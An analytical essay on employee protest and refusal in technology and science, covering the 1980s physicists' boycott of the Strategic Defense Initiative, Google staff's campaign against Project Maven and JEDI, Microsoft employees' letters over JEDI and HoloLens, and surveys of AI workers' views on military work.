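# Tech worker protest and refusal, from Project Maven to the letters of frontier AI lab staff

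## What employee refusal is and how its effects can be judged

In employee refusal, a company's staff withhold work or consent, or threaten to, in order to change what the company builds or sells. They are usually not asking for better pay or shorter hours, and some could lose money if they succeed, because the contract they oppose helps pay their salaries. Tech workers have used refusal mainly for two purposes. Staff at several large companies have tried to stop military work since 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Since 2023, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI have used similar methods over the safety and pace of that work. In a 2024 letter, for instance, a group of current and former staff asked for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers.

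The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. It buys office software and cloud storage as well as systems that help choose targets, and an engineer working on a general-purpose product may not know which of these it will be used for. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Staff who object to that training are asking for much more than staff who want a large software company to drop one Pentagon contract. The software company could keep the rest of its business, but a frontier lab that stopped training frontier models would give up most of its reason to exist.

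### Forms of pressure

The easiest step a worker can take is to ask a question at a staff meeting or on an internal message board, which carries little risk and sometimes brings out facts about a project that most of the staff did not know. A petition collects names, so managers can count the dissenters and the dissenters can find one another. A public letter makes the dispute visible outside the company to customers, journalists and legislators, and also to the signers' future employers.

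Refusing a task goes further, because the worker withholds something the company is paying for. An engineer may decline to write one piece of code or to join one team while doing everything else in the job. The manager can hand the task to a colleague or treat the refusal as misconduct. Disclosure means giving inside information to a regulator, a journalist or the public, and it can end in dismissal or a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish such reports, but they cover only certain wrongs and dangers. Strikers stop work together and usually lose their wages while they do. A research strike is narrower, because staff withhold only the work that would most improve a core product and carry on with their other duties. Resignation comes last because the worker gives up a salary, often some unvested shares, and a position inside the company that makes the decisions.

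The order is only rough. Signing a petition may be much riskier for someone whose visa depends on the employer than resigning is for a researcher with three job offers.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit is leaving, as when a member quits or a customer buys from someone else. Voice is agitating for change from within. Resignation is exit and a petition is voice, while refusing a task has something of both, since the worker leaves a project but stays at the company.

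Leaving and speaking up can each weaken the other. Hirschman observed that people who can easily leave often do not bother to speak up. Those who leave over a principle also tend to be those who cared most about it, so a company that loses twenty objectors has probably lost the people most likely to organise the next petition. Conversely, staff who think their complaints are having an effect put off leaving, and an employer whose critics complain every year but stay may conclude that they will never leave.

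Voice still depends on some possibility of exit. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach models this relation as a game. Members of an organisation can leave, though they lose something by doing so, and leaders can keep them by choosing a policy they like better. Voice also has drawbacks for members, but those who have it get a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. Leaders can also suppress voice and exit. In the technology industry, non-disparagement agreements do some of this by having workers promise not to criticise their employer, even after they leave, sometimes on pain of losing equity.

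Hirschman later found a case in which exit and voice worked together. His 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, describes how mass flight to West Germany and growing street demonstrations together brought down the East German government in 1989. A wave of resignations with public explanations might work in a similar way. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the view that easy exit is the only source of power, arguing that people who find it hard to leave may organise and speak together for that very reason. If that is right, a colleague who has nowhere else to do the same work may be a better recruit for a long campaign than a researcher with three job offers.

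### Where the leverage was supposed to come from

Leverage is the damage that employees can credibly threaten to do to an employer that ignores them. Software engineers seemed to have an unusual amount of it, and AI researchers even more. Few people have their skills, and a departing engineer takes away knowledge of a system that a successor may need months to rebuild. The companies had also recruited on their ideals, Google with the motto "Don't be evil" and OpenAI with a mission to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Such appeals give employees a standard to hold their employer to, and a public dispute about those ideals can put off potential recruits as well as current staff.

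Suppose a contract would bring in a profit of $10 million, but 20 engineers would quit over it and each would cost $1 million to replace. Replacing them would cost $20 million, so the company would do better to drop the contract. If the profit were $100 million, the company would do better to keep the contract, and the engineers would lose. They would also lose if the company could replace each of them for $200,000, because replacing all 20 would cost only $4 million. This last case is an example of substitution, in which another worker, company or machine does the work that someone has refused. The calculation leaves out the company's reputation, which is hard to price and may matter more than the cost of replacing the engineers.

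### Three tests

A campaign can succeed in three senses that are easily confused in reporting. The employer may concede something, the concession may last, and the work that employees refused to do may stop everywhere, not just at their company. A company may cancel a contract and a rival may sign it within the month. A company may also concede nothing while publicity from the campaign leads a legislature to act. Even when all three outcomes are clear, it can be uncertain whether the campaign caused them, since employers drop projects for many reasons and seldom credit their critics.

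The answers differed sharply in an earlier campaign by academic scientists against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The programme, widely known as Star Wars, grew out of President Ronald Reagan's call in March 1983 for a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. In the autumn of 1984 the organisation in charge of SDI set up an office to draw universities and small businesses into the research. The following summer, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating petitions, which they later merged. Signers promised neither to solicit nor to accept SDI funds, according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. They were potential grant recipients, not Pentagon employees, so "the employer" in this case is the agency funding the research.

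In the draft that Physics Today printed in July 1985, the Cornell physicists wrote that the SDI programme "and its political acceptance" depended crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers. They therefore saw two sources of leverage, their labour and their endorsement. The endorsement seems to have mattered more to the organisers. Anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, but the signers wanted Congress and the public to hear them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* (October 1986), John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, reasoned that if scientists could slow the growth of SDI, Congress would have time to reassess it and would scuttle it.

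It did extremely well as a petition. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. *Science and the Military*, an early 1988 special issue of the antiwar magazine Science for the People, gives the fullest count, with more than 7,000 signers in the United States and over 12,000 worldwide. The American signers included 19 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 57 per cent of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

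It is less clear how much labour these people were withholding. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985, but that the petition had made less headway among the university's engineers. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the department's faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. Simon Worden, an SDI official with an interest in playing down the pledge, told Physics Today that very little of the programme's work was basic research and that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. Still, a theoretical physicist with no prospect of an SDI grant gave up almost nothing by signing, and the programme lost almost nothing either. At Princeton, however, where three-quarters of the physics faculty joined the pledge, organisers expected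 signers to lose research money, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.

Staff at government and industrial laboratories were closest to the weapons work, but they were in a harder position because they had little say over where their funding came from. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories told Science for the People that, for them, pledging not to work on SDI amounted to announcing that they wanted to quit. Because a pledge would have meant losing their jobs, he and others chose a milder form of pressure and wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research. Over 2,100 scientists and engineers from more than 130 laboratories signed it.

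David Parnas, a computer scientist, was one of a few individuals who did give something up. In 1985 he resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He conceded that his resignation would not stop the programme, but argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not work refused to take part. The argument is sound, but its condition was far from met. A polling firm surveyed 549 members of the American Physical Society for SDI's critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and found 62 per cent against deploying such a system and 23 per cent in favour. But they favoured basic laboratory research, which was much of what the universities were being offered money to do, by 77 per cent to 21.

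The agency's spokesman told Science for the People in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". James Ionson, who ran the office that dealt with universities, held that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". He was bluntly claiming that refusers could be replaced, and the funding figures support him. In constant 1982 dollars, SDI funding to academic institutions rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, while the pledge was spreading, and stood at $101.3 million in 1987. The fall in 1987 is compatible with some effect of the boycott, and equally with a tighter budget. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of the programme, was less dismissive. He admitted in 1986 that he was disappointed and that the signature drive was "having a lot of impact", by which he seems to have meant impact on opinion.

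The pledge most plausibly had an effect in Congress. Aides told the magazine that a stream of critical statements from scientists had reduced support for SDI, though they could not separate the effect of the boycott from that of the laboratory letter and the technical studies that came out around the same time. Between fiscal years 1985 and 1993, appropriations averaged 29 per cent below what the administration requested, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress. But the shortfall was at least 20 per cent in every one of those years, and fiscal 1985 began in October 1984, months before anyone had signed the pledge, so Congress was already cutting the requests by then. GAO also judged the requests themselves unrealistic, so some of the gap reflects the administration's optimism. The pledge may have helped to keep the cuts going, but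 it is hard to credit it with more than that.

The government had spent $30.4 billion on the boycotted missile-defence programme by 1993, but it had not built the shield Reagan described. *Discursive Choices*, a scholarly study of the boycott, describes the result as a greatly enlarged research programme and not a working weapon. This was partly because of physics and partly because of events in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush narrowed the mission in 1991 to protection against limited strikes, and the Soviet Union, whose missiles the shield was meant to stop, dissolved the same year. In May 1993, President Bill Clinton's defence secretary declared the Star Wars era over and renamed the organisation. The administration then asked for $3.8 billion for the following year, the same as Congress had appropriated for 1993, and made defences against shorter-range missiles the top priority.

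The idea of shooting down missiles from orbit has since returned. President Donald Trump announced a national missile defence system called Golden Dome in May 2025, and defence companies are seeking to build its space-based interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Congress is again cutting funds, and in November 2026 Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). That same week, the programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money the government had already committed (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

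## Google and Project Maven, the main evidence that refusal works

The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 had a stronger position than the physicists who boycotted SDI, because their company was already building the software. Less than three months after the press revealed Google's role, the company decided not to renew its contract, and a week later it published limits on its military use of AI. People who think employee refusal can work usually point to this case first. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, also says that employees forced Google to withdraw.

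### A contract that few employees knew about

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than human analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that broke the news in March 2018, reported that the Pentagon wanted software to identify vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. Google won a share of the work in September 2017. Until then, it had kept its distance from the military. It had pulled one of its robotics firms out of a Pentagon competition, according to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*, and had cut some of the defence contracts of Skybox, a satellite start-up it bought and later sold.

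A Google spokesperson made the company's contribution sound modest, saying that Google was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, and that the system would flag images in unclassified data for human review. The employees who later protested called it a customised surveillance engine. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an internal timeline that better supports the employees' description. Google engineers were continually working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and in October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use it. This work mattered for the employees' leverage because the military would lose Google's engineers if the company withdrew, even though, as Gizmodo pointed out during the protests,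 it could keep using the open-source software.

Google worked for the Pentagon through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, on terms that barred press releases unless both companies agreed. In emails from September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud division, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but the company never did.

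Google stood to gain much more from Maven than its managers told staff. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told them that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Black put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, although Black's wording could also refer to the programme's entire budget. She described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, and noted that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". That plan led to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract, which could be worth $10 billion over ten years.

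Most employees outside the cloud division heard about Maven only in February 2018, five months after Google signed, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Questions spread on internal message boards and a mailing list. Some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions the company should discuss. Greene defended the project at a staff meeting and said the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Google later held several debates with speakers on both sides, but the ethics policy managers had promised within a few weeks did not appear.

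### The engineers who refused a task

Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap because they did not think the company should help the government wage war. A commercial cloud normally stores many customers' data on shared machines. An air gap puts one customer's data and computing on separate hardware, cut off from the rest of the network, and government agencies with sensitive data often want this. Amazon and Microsoft already offered it, and without it Google would struggle to get the certification it needed for classified work.

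Four current and former employees described the episode to Bloomberg without naming themselves or the engineers. One person said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had told the engineers the company would postpone the feature. Another said only that the engineers had reduced its scope. As of June, Bloomberg could not establish whether Google still planned to build the air gap.

These engineers seemed easy to replace, since the feature was not technically very difficult and Google could have given the job to someone else. That managers gave way suggests they were worried about something besides the labour, perhaps how other staff would react if they overrode nine respected colleagues. The "Group of Nine", as they became known, had admirers across the company, and Bloomberg's sources called their boycott a catalyst for the larger protests. There was a precedent. After Edward Snowden's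 disclosures about government surveillance in 2013, several engineers confronted Hölzle and threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped, and Hölzle voiced support for them. The 2018 refusal is the closest the Maven campaign came to a strike, but it is also one of the least documented parts of the campaign, since all public accounts of it are anonymous.

### The letter and the resignations

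The staff letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The letter demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints both demands in full.

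Much of the letter is about Google's interests. The signers argued that Maven would irreparably damage the company's brand and its "ability to compete for talent" when it was already struggling to keep the public's trust. They wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not make the work any less risky for Google, because its history, motto and reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart.

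*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), in The New York Times, reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. By the middle of May the total was close to 4,000. At the start of June, Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) cited a source who put it at more than 4,600. Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 signers were about 5 per cent of the full-time staff. This small minority included people whom Google found hard to replace. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that many of the company's leading AI researchers feared Maven was a first step towards using their work in advanced weapons.

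About a dozen employees resigned. Some news reports put the number in the dozens, but Gizmodo, which interviewed several of them, counted about 12, and Reuters' source said at least 13. Many wrote explanations that circulated inside the company, so their resignations were also a form of protest. Besides drone warfare, some objected to Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference or to its handling of diversity, and several felt that executives had stopped listening. One decided to leave after realising that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google to anyone else.

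Groups outside Google also pressed the company. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, wrote to Pichai and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin on 12 March, before the staff letter became public. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, began a petition asking IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work too. A group of academics then published a letter supporting the employees, which repeated the demand to end the contract and asked Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and to back a treaty against autonomous weapons. The academics' letter had just over 90 signatories on the day of its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 by 25 June, according to ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. Only about 700 had signed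 by the day of Google's decision, so the larger figure overstates the pressure on the company at the time. Still, the signers included prominent computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, and Google did much of its recruiting in their field.

In mid-May, Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway Google. An organiser writing in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 3* (2018) remembered months without much sense of progress, and then "all of a sudden we got this huge concession".

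### Why Google gave way

On 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud division's weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract. The company would continue the work until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, rather than cancel immediately as the signers had asked. The Intercept reported that day that Google had also made no promise to stay out of other military AI contracts. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) relays Gizmodo's report, based on three sources, that Greene attributed the decision to the backlash, which she said had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

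"Backlash" could mean angry staff, bad press or both. Google certainly feared bad press. The Intercept had published the leaked emails the day before. A week later, Greene admitted in an internal note that the $9 million figure had been wrong, and said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle". But the coverage depended heavily on employees, who told reporters about the mailing-list discussions, described their resignations and let journalists see internal documents. Without the internal revolt there would have been much less to report, so the coverage is better understood as a way the staff's pressure reached Google than as a separate cause of the decision.

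The same goes for recruitment. If Google gave way because it feared losing AI researchers or failing to hire new ones, it was responding to the leverage claimed in the letter. Wakabayashi and Shane reported that the company hoped to prevent a rebellion, and there were signs of one. More than 700 employees had joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, where they discussed ways to protest, and some planned a public rally in San Francisco in July to coincide with a Google conference.

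Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran Maven, blamed the loss on secrecy. He told a conference in November 2019 that Maven was "not a weapons project" and that the public had misunderstood it because Google was reluctant to discuss its role. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said, according to Breaking Defense (2019). His explanation has some support from Tyler Breisacher, an engineer who resigned in April, who also complained of poor communication and thought that managers had not expected the project to be so controversial. But Shanahan was explaining why the protest grew, not why Google yielded to it. His account also implies that Google might have kept the contract if it had announced Maven openly and described it accurately, which is more troubling for organisers.

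Suppose again that each departing engineer costs $1 million to replace. Thirteen resignations would then cost $13 million, almost as much as the $15 million Google expected over 18 months, most of which would not have been profit. The initial contract was hardly worth a dozen departures, but a business worth $250 million a year would have been, and so would a good chance at JEDI. Managers must therefore have expected many more people to leave, worried about the brand, or believed they could drop Maven and still win other defence work. The last is quite likely, because Google was still pursuing other Pentagon cloud contracts later that month. If so, the employees won partly because Google thought it could meet their demand without giving up other defence work.

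Even so, the decision is hard to explain without them. The Pentagon was still interested in Maven and allocated another $100 million to it a month after the news broke. Google's withdrawal frustrated and even angered defence officials, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. In an interview with Business Insider, Breisacher credited months of petitions, internal debate and people quitting. Breisacher was one of those who quit, and so had an interest in that account, but the 2018 reporting doesn't point to a stronger cause.

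### What the AI Principles allowed

The employees' other demand was for a policy against ever building warfare technology. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, a list of seven objectives followed by four kinds of AI application that it would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
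- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- tools for surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- systems built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law.

This was a real commitment, and few companies of Google's size had made a similar one, but it fell well short of what the letter asked for. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It also reserved the right to adapt its approach over time, and named no outside body that could enforce the commitment.

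The wording might not even have excluded Maven. Google had always said that the project was non-offensive and that the software only flagged images for people to review. On that description, its principal purpose was analysis, even if the military later used the results to choose targets. The staff had anticipated this problem in their letter, which argued that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help launch weapons. A ban on warfare technology would have covered that use, but a ban on technology mainly meant to injure people lets Google decide what a system is mainly for.

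Observers immediately noticed gaps in Google's AI Principles. Kelleher (2018) headlined an article *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the pledge, but Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the Principles could stop the company from taking on another project like Maven. Before the Principles came out, Breisacher had worried that Google would leave itself some wiggle room.

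### The withdrawal from JEDI

In early October 2018, a few days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete for JEDI. It gave two reasons: it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the work were beyond its current government certifications. If the Principles were the deciding reason, the Maven campaign had led Google to give up a chance at a contract hundreds of times larger than the one employees had protested.

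Google did lack the certification for JEDI, which would hold classified data. In March it had received approval for "moderate" security, enough for almost 80 per cent of government cloud contracts, but Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* reports that rivals thought the requirements favoured Amazon, which already provided the CIA's cloud. A company that expects to lose a contract has an obvious reason to withdraw early and say it did so on principle.

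The Tech Workers Coalition disagreed. In a statement carried by CircleID (2018), it argued that Google had fully intended to bid, that its executives had spent many hours courting military officials, and that it "only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure". The history partly supports this. Google lacked the higher clearance throughout the months it pursued JEDI, and evidently thought it could catch up. Maven was supposed to help Google get the clearance faster, and the air gap was one of the requirements. Employees had helped to end Maven and to delay or scale back the air gap, so the missing clearance was partly a result of their refusal.

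But Google was behind its rivals before anyone protested, and there is no evidence that the nine engineers could have closed the gap by October even if they had agreed to do the work. Google also said that it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. That fits a sincere concern about the Principles, because a sole supplier would have had to host whatever the military chose to run, while one of several could have picked the harmless parts. It also suggests that Google had no general objection to military cloud work. Staff pressure probably made the decision easier but may not have changed the outcome, so JEDI is much weaker evidence than Maven that refusal works.

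### The contract ends and the programme continues

The employees clearly passed the first of the three tests of a campaign, since they won a concession from their employer. It was less clear whether the concession would last. In March 2019, as the contract expired, Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept (2019) took this as qualifying Google's promise to cut ties. The Principles stayed intact for longer, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

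It was even more doubtful that refusal could stop the work everywhere. After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defence firms approached the Pentagon and offered to take Google's place. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the department would go ahead even if it had to rely on less capable people, who might build a worse product and put soldiers in danger. Organisers at Google had often heard that someone else would build the system if they did not. They replied in the Tech Workers Coalition's newsletter that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse. Amazon employees did write to Jeff Bezos that summer to criticise the sale of facial recognition to governments, but one letter is far from an industry-wide refusal.

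The protest had some effect on the Pentagon. In a memo of 28 June 2018, an official warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". The department ordered a review of AI ethics by an advisory board of technology executives. It also suspended, at least temporarily, an internal discussion about making clearer to its weapons engineers that existing policy did not ban autonomous weapons. Maven continued, and according to Lawfare, its software reportedly supported US forces in the war against Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026.

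## The objection that employees should not decide military policy

In a democracy, voters choose the government and the government directs the armed forces. Critics of campaigns like the one at Google therefore argue that a company's engineers should not decide what software soldiers may use, because nobody elected the engineers and voters cannot remove them if they judge badly. The success of the Maven protest worries these critics. Microsoft's leaders set out this view at length after two groups of their employees asked them to follow Google's example.

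### The JEDI letter and Microsoft's reply

In October 2018 Microsoft announced that it would bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract that Google had just decided not to pursue. An anonymous group of employees posted an open letter on Medium asking the company not to bid. They said they had joined Microsoft to help with "empowering every person on the planet to achieve more", not to end lives. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* reported that Medium had confirmed the writers worked at Microsoft. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, they asked how the people who build and maintain cloud services would know whether their work was aiding "profiling, surveillance, or killing".

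Microsoft told Computer Weekly that it had submitted its bid on 12 October and had no way to verify the letter. Anonymity protected the writers, but it also kept managers from counting them or judging whether anyone hard to replace was about to leave.

Brad Smith, the company's president, responded two weeks later in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that Americans owe a debt to their armed forces, which had helped to end slavery and defeat tyranny in Europe despite blemishes on their record, and that the people serving in them should have the best technology Microsoft makes. He argued that the rules should come from the civilians who control the military, in the executive branch, Congress and the courts, and that laws on weapons had repeatedly proved vital. Smith accepted that AI raised new questions, including whether weapons should act autonomously, and promised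 that Microsoft would press for laws to answer them. He argued that the company would have less opportunity to influence those answers if it left the market.

Smith did not expect every employee to agree. Some were citizens of other countries, and the personnel department would help anyone who wanted to work on something else move to another team. But Microsoft would continue its military work. Acquisition Talk's *Microsoft reaffirms support for DOD* (2018) records that in December he promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop."

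Only part of Smith's argument is about democracy. The debt to soldiers would exist no matter who made the rules, and Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has defended military work on that ground alone. The point about influence is a prediction, and the Maven case counts somewhat against it, because the Pentagon ordered a review of AI ethics after Google had said it was leaving. The democratic argument is that elected institutions should decide military policy, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon made it more bluntly than Smith had.

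### The HoloLens letter

HoloLens was Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, which overlaid digital images on what the wearer saw. In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt it for soldiers, under the name Integrated Visual Augmentation System. Under the contract, soldiers would use the headset to fight as well as to rehearse and train, and one stated aim was "increased lethality".

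On 22 February 2019 a group of employees sent Nadella and Smith a letter, which BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* printed in full. They made three demands:

- that Microsoft cancel the contract;
- that it stop developing any weapons technology and publish a policy saying so;
- that it appoint an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce that policy.

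They acknowledged that Microsoft had sold technology to the military before, but argued that it had never crossed the line into developing weapons. They added that the company's internal review process for AI ethics was opaque to workers and had not stopped this contract.

More than 50 people had signed the letter when BuzzFeed News published it, and the organisers counted over 100 signatures by the end of the first day, according to Common Dreams (2019). A few days later, a news report copied to a mailing list, Nexa's *Nadella*, put the total at about 250. Microsoft had over 130,000 employees, so even 250 signatures represented only about 0.2 per cent of its staff, compared with roughly 5 per cent of Google's staff for the Maven letter.

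Nadella replied within three days. He told CNN Business (2019) that Microsoft had made "a principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", but he promised to keep talking to employees.

*Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (Opinio Juris, 2019) objected to the word "withhold" because the Army was paying Microsoft to develop something new, not asking for a finished product that the company was keeping from it. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general who had little patience with the protesters, made much the same distinction in an interview with Marketplace (2019). He said that when the Pentagon wants 10,000 computers, it buys them from a company like Dell, but in the recent disputes it had asked a company to do research or adapt a product to provide a military capability. The distinction matters because companies routinely turn down development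 work for commercial reasons, and nobody thinks they are defying the electorate. It is less clear for HoloLens, because the commercial headset already existed and only the military version had to be developed.

Microsoft also made an exception to Nadella's principle in 2025, when it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military, which answers to an elected government.

Microsoft met none of the demands in the HoloLens or JEDI letters. It won the JEDI contract in October 2019, though the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal challenge from Amazon. In March 2021 the Army moved the headsets towards production with a deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The programme then had problems unrelated to ethics. Soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and Congress refused most of the money the Army wanted for buying more of them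 in 2023. In February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril, a defence company whose founder created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, would take over development and production, while Microsoft stayed on as a cloud supplier.

Microsoft eventually stopped building the headsets, but there is no sign that the letter contributed. The work moved to a company whose engineers joined to make military equipment and are presumably much less likely to write such a letter.

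### Whether the protesters spoke for the workforce

Defenders of military work often add that the protesters were few and unrepresentative. Latiff spoke of a small group who "view every piece of defense work as killing babies". If most technical staff were content to work for the Pentagon, a company that gave in to the protesters would be overriding most of its own employees as well as the government.

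*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine”?* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports how AI professionals felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. CSET used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas and emailed about 4,000 of them. Of those who responded, 38 per cent were positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative, including 7 per cent who were extremely negative. But only 160 people, or 4 per cent, responded, so the results may not reflect the views of the rest.

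The survey also contained an experiment that happens to resemble the HoloLens dispute. Each respondent read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for. Eight of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle were willing to work on the project, compared with 18 of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief. The groups were very small, but the difference was statistically significant. Those who disliked a contract mostly said they would avoid the project or raise concerns with a superior. Very few considered resigning or protesting in public.

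Machine-learning researchers looked more combative in a survey from the previous autumn. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people around the world who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) took part. The answers depended heavily on the application:

- 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons;
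- 20 per cent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies;
- 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

Fifty-nine per cent of respondents supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9 per cent opposed it. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up lethal autonomous weapons. That last figure should be heavily discounted, because people risk nothing by threatening to resign in a questionnaire. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, though Google denied that it was a weapon.

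The two surveys' results conflict less than they seem to. CSET asked mainly about Pentagon projects in general, while the strongest reactions in the survey by Zhang and colleagues were to weapons that kill without human control. The samples also differ, because Zhang and colleagues surveyed people with papers at elite conferences, many of them in universities. Even a minority of these researchers has leverage out of proportion to its size. Aiken was careful about reading her results as evidence of a "vocal minority", and told FedScoop that a significant part of the industry still felt strongly about not working with the Pentagon.

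Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, and should be read as records of opinion at the time. The same applies to a larger survey by the research organisation RAND, which questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021 and had a response rate of about 1 per cent. According to CSET's summary, most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

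Newer evidence is scarce and comes from people at the start of their careers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Of those who answered the question about military work, 47 per cent had no concern about it. Another 41 per cent would avoid teams that did or might do such work, but would still apply elsewhere in the same company. Only 12 per cent would refuse to apply to the company. Smith's offer of a transfer would therefore satisfy most of those who objected, provided they could tell which teams to avoid.

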